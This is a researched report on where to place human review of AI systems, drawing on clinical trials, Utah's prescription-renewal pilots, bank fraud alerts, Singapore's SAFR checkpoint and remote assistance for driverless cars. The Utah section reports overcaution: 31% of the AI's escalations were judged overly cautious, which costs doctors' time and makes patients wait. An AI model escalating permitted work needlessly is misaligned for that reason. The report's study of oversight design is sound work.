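The system scored higher than single agents and other multi-agent designs on all five safety benchmarks when it ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and on four of the five when it ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. These benchmarks mostly test whether a system refuses harmful requests, answers safety questions or follows a stated ethical priority. They do not measure how many errors in real prescriptions would reach a person.

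### Confident agents that ask for a person

The last agent to handle a case was usually more confident in cases the system flagged for human oversight than in those it did not. Most cases with confidence above about 0.90 were rated high or critical risk. The score measures the agent's confidence in its risk rating, so a high score can mean high confidence that a case is dangerous.

Low confidence alone is therefore a poor trigger. The clinic would do better to send a high-risk renewal to the doctor however confident the agent is, and a low-risk renewal only when the agent is unsure. A high-risk renewal that the agent confidently rates as low-risk would still go out without the doctor seeing it. Kim, Jeong and colleagues show that requests for a person tended to accompany high risk ratings, but an agent's rating is not an independent measure of danger.

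In their small study, six doctors each worked through 20 triage scenarios. For each one, they chose an action before seeing the system's decision and a diagram of how the case had moved between tiers. They then commented on the agents' reasoning and rated whether human oversight had been necessary. The system was right in 8 of the 20 scenarios (40%) alone and in 12 (60%) with the doctors' feedback. The doctors averaged 51.8% on their own.

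The feedback corrected 4 of the system's 12 wrong answers and spoiled none of the 8 right ones. The catch rate was 33% and the wrong-override rate was zero, but neither figure is precise with so few scenarios. If feedback were equally likely to correct or spoil an answer, four changes would still all go in the same direction about one time in eight. "Right" here means only that an answer matched the priority assigned in the triage benchmark, such as fairness or avoiding risk.

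The doctors' ratings of whether oversight was necessary were moderately consistent (an intraclass correlation of 0.61, where 1 is perfect consistency), but they did not agree on how well the system had handled safety risks (a correlation slightly below zero). Even if the gain from 40% to 60% is real, the doctors reviewed all 20 scenarios, so it does not show what would happen if they saw only the escalated ones. The study also does not compare escalation with human sign-off.

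### Sweden: one radiologist or two

Larger trials of escalation use a single AI system. Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned women in the public screening programme to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by AI. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists interpret the images, so it affected both the number of readers and what they saw.

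The first results covered 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under the usual reading, a difference that just missed statistical significance. They recalled 2.2% of women, compared with 2.0%, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises a later analysis, in which the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 under the usual reading, and the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Sending one examination in eight to two radiologists and the rest to one would save about that much.

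The trial's most recent results cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* calls their rate a key indicator of a programme's quality, since these cancers tend to be more aggressive. The AI group had 12% fewer of them. This difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to test whether AI-supported reading was no worse. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

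This is strong evidence that a score can direct a second reader's time well. It does not show that a score can replace the first reader, because a radiologist looked at every examination, including those with a score of 1. The trial also cannot separate the benefit of having two people read high-scoring examinations from the benefit of the software's help with the images. A clinic that released low-scoring renewals without any human check would be relying on a practice that was not tested in MASAI.

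### Kenya: interrupting a clinician

AI Consult interrupts a person's own work. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built it into the software its staff use for patient records. Most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. As an officer fills in the record, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks each part and returns a colour. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though the officer can still keep the original decision.

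*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda decided which problems should interrupt an officer. Penda wrote definitions and examples of each alert colour into the model's instructions. Missing vital signs continued to trigger red alerts, because an officer needs them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Gaps in the patient's history had also triggered red alerts, but filling them all would have changed officers' routine too much, so Penda relaxed that criterion. Testing also exposed a loop in which acknowledging one alert set off another check, and sometimes another alert, before the officer had finished typing.

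Timing mattered as much as severity. Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The software now runs the check whenever the officer leaves an important field. In a chain of agents, this would mean stopping a doubtful reading at intake, before other agents build on it. An earlier version that gave advice only on request had not worked well either, reaching about 60% of visits.

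In the first large study, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the officers at 15 clinics and compared almost 40,000 visits. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The physicians also judged care only from the written records, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care.

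The alerts had little effect until Penda worked on how officers used them. For officers without the tool, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have received. At first, both groups finished 35–40% of visits with a red alert unresolved. Penda then made the software faster, coached the officers and told each one how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among officers who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% in the other group.

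*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether patients did better. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and analysed data from 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers estimated a plausible effect of between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. The tool improved the quality of the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans that officers recorded, and the researchers found no sign that it caused harm.

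An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated 91.8% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officers' response was justified in only 28.4%. False alarms were therefore rare by the panel's standard, but officers left much of the good advice unused. Some of it may have been hard to act on during a consultation, since the median length was 11 minutes.

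Some patients may have benefited greatly. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes an officer who heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and credits AI Consult with prompting a referral. A specialist confirmed a heart problem. A modest benefit would have been hard to detect in the trial because few patients had a treatment failure, follow-up lasted only two weeks, and Penda already had a strong quality programme. Results might also differ in public or rural clinics.

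In both MASAI and AI Consult, a person handles every case and a single AI system influences how much extra attention the case gets, so neither tests a multi-agent system. If the clinic's agents handled renewals on their own, no person would see the cases they failed to escalate.

### Cases wrongly judged safe

If the system wrongly judges a case safe, the reviewer never sees it and cannot correct the error, and the clinic may not learn of it. A low escalation rate, in Utah's renewal pilot or elsewhere, can mean either that the cases are safe or that the trigger is missing the dangerous ones.

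The AI Consult study includes rare data on cases that raised no alarm, because its physicians rated a random sample of visits of every colour. The table gives the share of visits with a clinically meaningful error, grouped by the last colour the software returned for that part of the visit.

| Last colour | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment | Error in choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
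| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

For diagnosis and treatment, the colours ranked visits in the right order, but physicians still found a diagnostic error in one green visit in five and a treatment error in one in three. For the choice of tests, the colour made no real difference. These rates are approximate, since two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappas from 0.22 to 0.29).

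Most errors occurred in yellow and green visits because those visits were far more common than red ones. The confidence intervals that Korom and colleagues report imply roughly 300 red, 1,400 yellow and 1,200 green visits for diagnosis. On those numbers, red visits contained about one in six diagnostic errors. Some yellow and green visits had started red and improved after the officer responded, so this share understates how many errors the alerts reached. Even so, a clinic that sent only red visits to a doctor could leave most of its errors in place.

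Breast screening has the same problem. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* retrospectively scored images from women in Norway's screening programme with two versions of the software. The older version, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found but only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, the other 55% would have gone to a single radiologist. Some of those cancers may not have been visible yet, so a second radiologist might not have found them all.

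The newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% but left the second at 44.5%. It was better at detecting cancers that radiologists were already finding, but no better at detecting those they had missed. A clinic that tested a new trigger only on errors its doctors had caught could wrongly conclude that the trigger was also getting better at finding errors they had missed.

### Random audits

The usual reply is to audit cases the system did not escalate. At the 20% threshold, the clinic releases 190 renewals a day without review, 10 of them wrong. Suppose a doctor checks ten of the 190 at random each day. After 20 working days, the doctor might have found 10 errors in 200 renewals, or 5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 9%, or 5 to 17 wrong renewals a day. This estimate is imprecise, but the clinic would learn from it that its trigger is missing many errors.

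Audits are less informative about rare disasters. If the doctor checks 200 renewals and finds no dangerous one, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or nearly three a day. As a rule of thumb, when n checks find no dangerous renewals, the rate could still be up to about 3/n. To show that fewer than one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, the doctor would have to check about 3,000 without finding any. At ten a day, that takes more than a year, and the clinic may have changed its agents by then.

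A clinic can learn more from the same effort by checking some groups more heavily. In the earlier table, 45 of the 190 released renewals score between 5% and 20%, and the other 145 score lower. Suppose the doctor checks five from each group every day and after 20 days has found 13 errors among 100 higher-scoring renewals and 3 among 100 lower-scoring ones. The doctor would then estimate 45 × 0.13 + 145 × 0.03, or about 10 errors a day. Without weighting by group size, the 16 errors in 200 checks would wrongly suggest 15 a day. The low-scoring group still needs some checks, because confident mistakes end up there.

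*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports a trial that randomly offered an MRI scan to some of the women who had a clear mammogram but an AI score in the top 6.9%. Checking only the most suspicious of the released cases in this way gives a second chance to patients who may need it most, but it cannot be used to estimate how many cancers are among the women with low scores.

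Audits protect few patients directly. Ten checks out of 190 would catch only about one in twenty of the missed errors, and only if the doctor made them before the orders left the clinic. Audits are mainly useful for learning when to lower a threshold or add a rule. At ten minutes each, ten audits add an hour and forty minutes to the five hours the doctor spends on escalated cases.

The auditing doctor should not know which renewals the system escalated, since a doctor who knows that a renewal passed as safe may read it less carefully. The clinic could mix audited renewals into the ordinary queue. It should also give the doctor the original record. If the doctor saw only "stable on 5 mg daily" and not the woman's message about taking her tablets every other day, the audit would count her renewal as correct.

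## Starting with full review and reducing it in stages

A clinic needs past cases with known answers to set an escalation threshold or decide how many audits to run. A clinic with new agents has none, but it can collect them by having a person review every case at first. It can then reduce the review in stages as the results come in.

The longest version has four stages: live supervision, approval of every order before it leaves the clinic, retrospective review of every order, and review of only a random sample and the cases the agents escalate.

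Under retrospective review, the doctor can no longer stop a wrong order, but if the review covers every order, the clinic still learns about every mistake the doctor can find. Sampling also loses most of that information. Results that justify the move to retrospective review may therefore not be enough to justify sampling.

### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

Utah is trying this sequence on real prescriptions, but without the live supervision. Doctronic, a telehealth company, runs an AI system that renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. State and federal laws do not allow an AI program to do this, but *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Utah officials waived the requirements and that the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

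The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. A patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the bottle or label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, and sends the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. Otherwise it asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests, applies clinical guidelines, and either recommends the renewal or escalates the case. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

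The agreement describes all this as "a multi-agent AI system" but does not list the agents or explain how they share the work. It mentions a language model that reviews every conversation for quality, but not whether agents ever reach different answers or what happens if they do. The pilot's results are therefore evidence about sign-off on the system as a whole, but not about adjudication when agents' answers differ.

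Review shrinks in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every decision before the order goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month and analyse the escalated cases each quarter.

Press accounts differ from the agreement on two points. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The signed agreement sets it at 250 patients in total. Its drug list has 192 entries in nine classes, so a threshold for each class would have meant reviewing 2,250 prescriptions. If 250 patients each renew one drug, the average is 1.3 patients per drug, and doctors may review no cases for some drugs before the phase ends. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill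 pilot program in Utah* also reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase. Unless the state has amended the agreement, doctors must check every case in that phase.

The list leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The system may not start a new drug or change a dose. The laboratory exclusion is loose, since ramipril and spironolactone are both on the list although both call for blood tests. Surescripts would probably show that the woman in the clinic example had started spironolactone. It would not reliably show a blood result, so the system would have to rely on her memory of her last test.

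Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that in October 2026 a doctor still had to approve every recommended renewal. The agreement's 12-month term ended late that month and can be extended once, by up to a year. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), published on 4 November, reports that the state kept the programme after criticism and dropped two drugs from the list, but does not mention an extension.

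### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. For every 100 requests, that gives:

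| System's decision | Physician's judgement | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 65 or 66 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information | 6 or 7 |
| Escalated | Agreed | 19 |
| Escalated | Overly cautious | 9 |

The nine overcautious escalations use up doctors' time and may make patients wait. The six or seven renewals in the second row matter more once doctors stop approving orders in advance, because the system would then send them to the pharmacy. A clinic with 220 requests a day would have about 14 such renewals. Most would probably do no harm, since a doctor can want a blood result without thinking the drug is dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports that the disagreements in roughly the first three months carried risks ranging from none to "minor-to-moderate".

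Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals now that it knows which escalations were overcautious. This is equivalent to raising an escalation threshold, which would remove some of the nine unnecessary escalations but could also approve, without review, some of the 19 cases that doctors wanted to see. The state's AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

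Neither outlet gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The precision of the 91% agreement rate depends heavily on that number. If there were 250 requests, the rate would represent agreement on about 164 of 180 recommendations, with a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94%. If there were only 50, it would represent agreement on about 33 of 36, with an interval of 78% to 97%.

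### Why 91% agreement is weak evidence of safety

Doctronic's own physicians made the judgements. They may have been scrupulous, but their employer benefits if the review ends. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so a renewal could count as agreement even if the AI had misread something or failed to ask about it.

A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information, and usually thought the renewal could go ahead. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician accepted it raises the figure from 91% to 97%. But this second review could only raise the figure, because no second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had accepted. The two figures imply that the second physician overruled the first on about four requests in every 100. If the two are equally strict on average, a second physician would also have objected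 to about four of the accepted renewals.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, claims that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is encouraging if the reviewers are usually right, but agreement doesn't help when they and the AI both miss the same thing, such as an overdue test that nobody mentioned.

Agreement also doesn't measure patient outcomes. About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents from the company or the public, but a patient whose potassium rose might never connect it with the way she renewed her prescription. The state also had no robust evidence of benefit by then, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

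The evidence before launch was weaker still. Doctronic's proposal cited a study in which its treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care visits. The company's founders were among the study's authors, and urgent care differs from renewing long-term medicines. In March 2026, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* criticised the limited evidence and the lack of any plan for independent evaluation. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

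### The licensing board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor may adjust a dose, notice a side effect or find that a drug no longer works. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment can stay on poor treatment for months or years.

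The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a licensed physician was approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. The state also promised that the second phase would not begin until the first had demonstrated "consistent safety".

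This is a good answer for the first phase but a poor one for the later phases, which were the reason for running the pilot, because the agreement names its benchmarks without giving the figures the system must reach. One benchmark is how often physicians agree with the AI. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June that agreement rates do not establish safety on their own. It wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the system misses important problems, wrongly approves or refuses renewals, or serves some groups of patients worse than others.

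The board's criticism did change the pilot. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and adding checks for several other drugs. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, the system would have to ask about bleeding, recent or planned procedures and certain new medicines. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. These patients would also see a physician at about 90 days and twice a year after that, and the system would need current laboratory results on file. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, the office also proposed a blood test and a later visit.

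The office was less strict about medical records in general. It considered making renewal conditional on access to the patient's health record or a free telehealth appointment, but recommended that Doctronic encourage both instead and record why patients decline. It reasoned that ordinary renewals often happen without a full record too. In Utah, a pharmacist can already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation, and doctors covering for colleagues have little time for each request in their queue. Many people also have no regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate, and a strict rule would exclude some of them.

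The comparison is fair up to a point. Patients who run out of medicine can come to harm, and not all of them would get a careful doctor's review without the AI. But the memorandum concedes that past records help most with long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. It also relies on the claim that the list already excludes the drugs for which records matter most, which is hard to reconcile with its own call for blood tests before some renewals.

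### Live supervision and the meaning of zero

Utah's pilot began by requiring approval before the AI acted. Google's AMIE, the research system from which g-AMIE was adapted, was supervised more closely when it began talking with real patients. In a clinic study with 100 patients, people watched its conversations live and never needed to stop one for safety reasons.

The two starting points suit different risks. If a chatbot gives a falsely reassuring reply to a patient who describes chest pain, the patient can come to harm during the conversation, so approving a report afterwards may be too late. A renewal has no effect until the order is sent, so a doctor who approves it beforehand gives the patient much the same protection without sitting through the questions.

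If 100 conversations pass with zero stops, the true stop rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence, so the result doesn't prove that stops are hardly ever necessary. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no stops in 100 conversations would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 3%, the chance falls to just under 5%, the cutoff for 95% confidence, and at higher rates it is lower still.

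The upper limit p after n cases without an event solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small rates, this gives the 3/n rule of thumb for audits, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Cases reviewed without an event | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

The true rate may be far below the limit, but the study cannot rule out a rate of 3%. At that rate, a service that handled 220 conversations a day would need six or seven stops a day.

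The calculation assumes that supervisors notice every conversation they ought to stop. If they notice only 70% of them, the limit after 100 conversations without a stop rises from 3% to about 4%. The calculation also assumes that future patients will resemble the first ones, which is doubtful for any service that people choose to try. A trial should also count the corrections supervisors make with patients afterwards, because stopping a conversation is drastic and a supervisor may let a smaller mistake pass. If two systems needed no stops but one needed 20 corrections and the other none, the first should be given less freedom.

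### When to reduce review

A newer Utah pilot has clearer rules. It involves Nolla Health's app, which prescribes acne creams and gels based on photographs of a patient's face. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) sets out the pilot's pass marks, and HealthDay gives the patient numbers.

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Review before the order goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
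| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Sampling | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |
| Needed to advance | Benchmarks without figures | 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

A hard stop is a fact about the patient that means the case must go to a physician. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation* describes another renewal pilot, run by the company Legion, and gives pregnancy, suicidality and severe side effects as examples of hard stops.

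Setting the pass mark in advance prevents a company from deciding later that whatever it scored was good enough. It also has to be clear whose agreement counts, because Doctronic's results would fail Nolla's test on the 91% agreement figure and pass it on the 97% figure.

Nolla's samples are small, though. If physicians agreed with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 89% to 98%. The hard-stop test is weaker than it looks, because only patients who have a reason to be stopped count towards it. If there are ten and the app catches them all, it could still be missing as many as 26% of such patients in the long run. That miss rate may be tolerable for acne creams, whose usual side effects are redness and dryness, but it would not be for blood thinners.

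A clinic should therefore set its requirement separately for each group of drugs, based on the harm it is prepared to risk. If it will accept one seriously wrong renewal in 100 for skin creams, it needs about 300 reviewed cream renewals with no serious errors. For anti-clotting drugs, where it might accept only one in 1,000, it needs ten times as many. Doctronic's list has five anti-clotting drugs among its 192 entries. If requests were spread evenly across the list, only six or seven of the first 250 patients would be taking an anti-clotting drug, and six renewals without a serious error are compatible with a true error rate of 39%. Doctors could stop approving cream renewals in advance long before they stopped doing so for anti-clotting drugs.

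The quality of the reviews matters as much as their number. Some reviewers should be independent of the supplier, read the patient's original record, and reach a decision before they see the system's. They should check a random share of the renewals that the first physician accepted, as well as the disputed ones. To test hard stops, the clinic can submit invented patients whose answers should trigger one, which would produce results much sooner than waiting for real cases.

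Before full retrospective review is reduced to sampling, I would also want to know what happened to the patients. The clinic could follow them until their supply runs out and compare their side effects, hospital visits and missed doses with those of similar patients whose doctors renewed their prescriptions in the usual way. This comparison would address the state's point that ordinary renewals are imperfect. An AI system that makes some mistakes may still be better than a rushed queue, but nobody can tell that from how often physicians agree with it.

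### When to restore it

The Utah agreement allows either the state's AI office or the company to end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but it does not specify any event that would return the pilot to an earlier phase. Officials may hesitate to cancel a popular service over a moderate problem. A clinic would do better to decide beforehand which events will bring back human approval for one group of drugs while the others continue as before.

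One missed hard stop or one serious injury should be enough to bring back fuller review, at least until someone has found the cause. Weaker signals include a rise in the number of cases that pharmacists send back, or a sudden change in the share of requests that the system recommends. If that share rose from 72% to 85% within a month, the cases might have become simpler, or the system might have stopped asking an awkward question. Random sampling alone would be slow to reveal a rare danger. If two of the month's renewals were dangerous and doctors read 10% of renewals at random, they would have only a 19% chance of reading at least one of the two.

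When the system changes, some of the review should also return. The health-law scholar Michelle Mello, whose commentary TechTarget summarises, warns that vendors can alter a tool after adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic hopes to add drugs once it has shown that the system is safe, and it can tune the system to escalate less often. The 250 reviewed patients would be poor evidence about a new drug, a less cautious setting or a new underlying model. Instead of starting over each time, the clinic could run the new version on old cases with known answers, then have a doctor approve its first few hundred orders in the groups that the change affects.

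A clinic can return to full review only if it has enough doctors. If it reaches the sampling phase with 220 requests a day and sees the same pattern as Utah, its doctors will have about 62 escalated cases and between 8 and 16 sampled renewals to read each day. If it has cut their hours to match, they cannot go back to reading all 220 the next morning. The clinic would have to let the agents continue unreviewed or make patients wait for their tablets, so it needs to arrange for extra doctors before it reduces review.

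## Evidence from banking, driverless cars and software

Most of the evidence from banking, driverless cars and software concerns single AI systems, but it covers two problems that the medical studies barely address, which are what a system does while it waits for a person and what happens when it asks too often. A clinic that is short of doctors can usually make a patient wait a day for a prescription renewal. A bank may have only minutes before a thief moves stolen money out of reach, and a driverless car that has stopped for advice may be blocking a junction. Software agents can run hundreds of commands while their user is away.

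### From payment alert to investigator

Suppose a bank customer sends £6,400 to an account she has never paid before. Monitoring software checks the payment against fixed rules and gives it a risk score. If the score is above the bank's threshold, the software holds the payment and opens an alert. An analyst looks at her past payments, the device she used and what the bank knows about the receiving account. The analyst can release the payment, phone her, or pass the case to an investigator, who can refuse the payment and freeze the account.

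This is escalation, with the same trade-off between missed and unnecessary alerts as in the clinic. But fraud is much rarer than the clinic's faulty drafts, so most alerts are false even when the software is good. Suppose the bank handles a million payments a day, of which 200 are fraudulent, and its software flags 80% of the fraudulent payments and 0.5% of the honest ones. The analysts receive 160 real alerts and 4,999 false ones, so 97% of alerts are false. At five minutes each, a day's alerts take 430 hours to clear, or about 54 eight-hour shifts. If the software flagged half as many honest payments, the bank would save more than 200 of those hours, but 94% of alerts would still be false.

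An analyst who released all these payments unread would be right 97% of the time and would stop no fraud. A bank that scored analysts on accuracy alone could therefore reward those who check nothing. It has to count the frauds they stop separately from the honest payments they release, just as the clinic needs both a catch rate and a wrong-override rate.

Several agents could prepare a case for the investigator. One might collect the account history, another might check the receiving account, and a third might draft a recommendation. The bank would then combine two placements, because the alert selects the case and the investigator signs off on a file that agents wrote. The investigator needs the transaction list as well as the summary, because an ordinary payment could look suspicious if the first agent left out three earlier payments to the same person.

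A bank can also place human review earlier in the process by having an agent propose new detection rules and its fraud team approve each one before it goes live. One rule affects thousands of payments, so it deserves far more of a reviewer's time than a single alert.

### Singapore's checkpoint for financial agents

In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a design for controlling agents that act inside financial systems. MAS developed it with banks and technology firms. Fintech News Singapore reports that SAFR is for agents that do more than make recommendations, such as those that start payments, submit trading orders or approve credit.

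Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes SAFR, which puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. The agent's proposal goes into a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Software first confirms that the proposal comes from a registered agent, then retrieves the controls that apply, which can come from regulation, the bank's own policies, product rules or the customer's instructions. A "disposition engine" tests the action against those controls and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe. A tamper-evident log records every decision.

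Under SAFR, the agent that split an £18,000 invoice into two payments could not skip the checkpoint or decide for itself whether to involve a person, but the bank would still need a control that adds payments together. A misread invoice is harder to stop. If an agent copied the wrong account number, its record would show that number and a plausible reason for the payment, which might then pass every control. Even if the payment reached a person, they could catch the mistake only by checking the original invoice.

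The log would help an investigator more than the clinic's record of who clicked "approve", since it keeps the evidence offered for each action.

Banks do not have to follow SAFR. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and it does not indicate what future rules will require. MAS set out its expectations separately, in its proposed Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management of November 2025. The guidelines cover agents, and Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) lists human oversight among their controls. Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS will finalise the guidelines soon.

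Firms have already applied SAFR to routine payments, document review in wealth management and drafting material for clients, according to Rajah & Tann Asia. These examples don't measure how many bad actions the checkpoint stops. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, an executive at the database company MongoDB argues that banks still need evidence on where human intervention catches real problems and where it only adds delay. His company sells to this market, but the evidence he calls for is missing, and going without it is expensive because of the cost of human review.

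A bank has less time than a clinic, but it often gets better feedback. It can hold a payment for a few minutes with little harm to most customers, whereas money that has left may be hard to recover. Customers usually complain when someone steals from them or when the bank blocks an honest payment, so the bank learns about many of its mistakes and can adjust its threshold. With money laundering, the bank's feedback is closer to a clinic's, because both parties want the payment to go through and neither will report it.

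### How a driverless car asks for help

Driverless cars generally stop and request remote assistance when they are unsure what to do, the engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025). Waymo's cars also send questions when they could continue without help. In a letter quoted by The Verge, Waymo calls this extra check "a helpful safety redundancy" and says the exchanges "typically last only seconds".

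The car's software usually stays in control. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 investigation of seven US operators by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that remote workers generally advise the car, approve a manoeuvre or clarify what its sensors show, but do not steer or brake. Tesla is an exception because its workers can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. At Waymo, only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped car, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

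Connection delay is one reason for this division of work. The companies that gave Markey's office average figures reported one-way delays of roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. The delay hardly matters when a car has already stopped, but a car travelling at 35 miles per hour covers almost five metres in 300 milliseconds and nearly eight in 500, before the worker has had any time to think.

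Remote workers therefore can't prevent a sudden collision. In one case that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but hit a student on foot, who reported minor injuries. The car's own braking was the only protection against the collision. A remote worker then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

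All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars request help. Without that number, an outsider who hears of one bad answer cannot tell whether such answers occur once in a thousand requests or once in ten million. Waymo (2026) reports that in February 2026 it had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one worker for every 43 cars. That is enough only if few cars request help at once.

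### The wrong answer about a school bus

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the NTSB's preliminary account, shows how a person can turn an automated system's correct decision into a wrong one. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

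The companies had all assured Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but in Austin it did not. When a car's software requests help because it cannot confidently identify a school bus, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. The same would be true of a clinic agent that checked with the doctor whether two drugs interact.

Markey's office wondered whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence had caused the mistake. The worker was in Michigan, and Waymo's average delay for its US staff is 150 milliseconds, so distance probably doesn't explain why the worker misjudged a stationary bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and its preliminary account does not establish what the worker could see.

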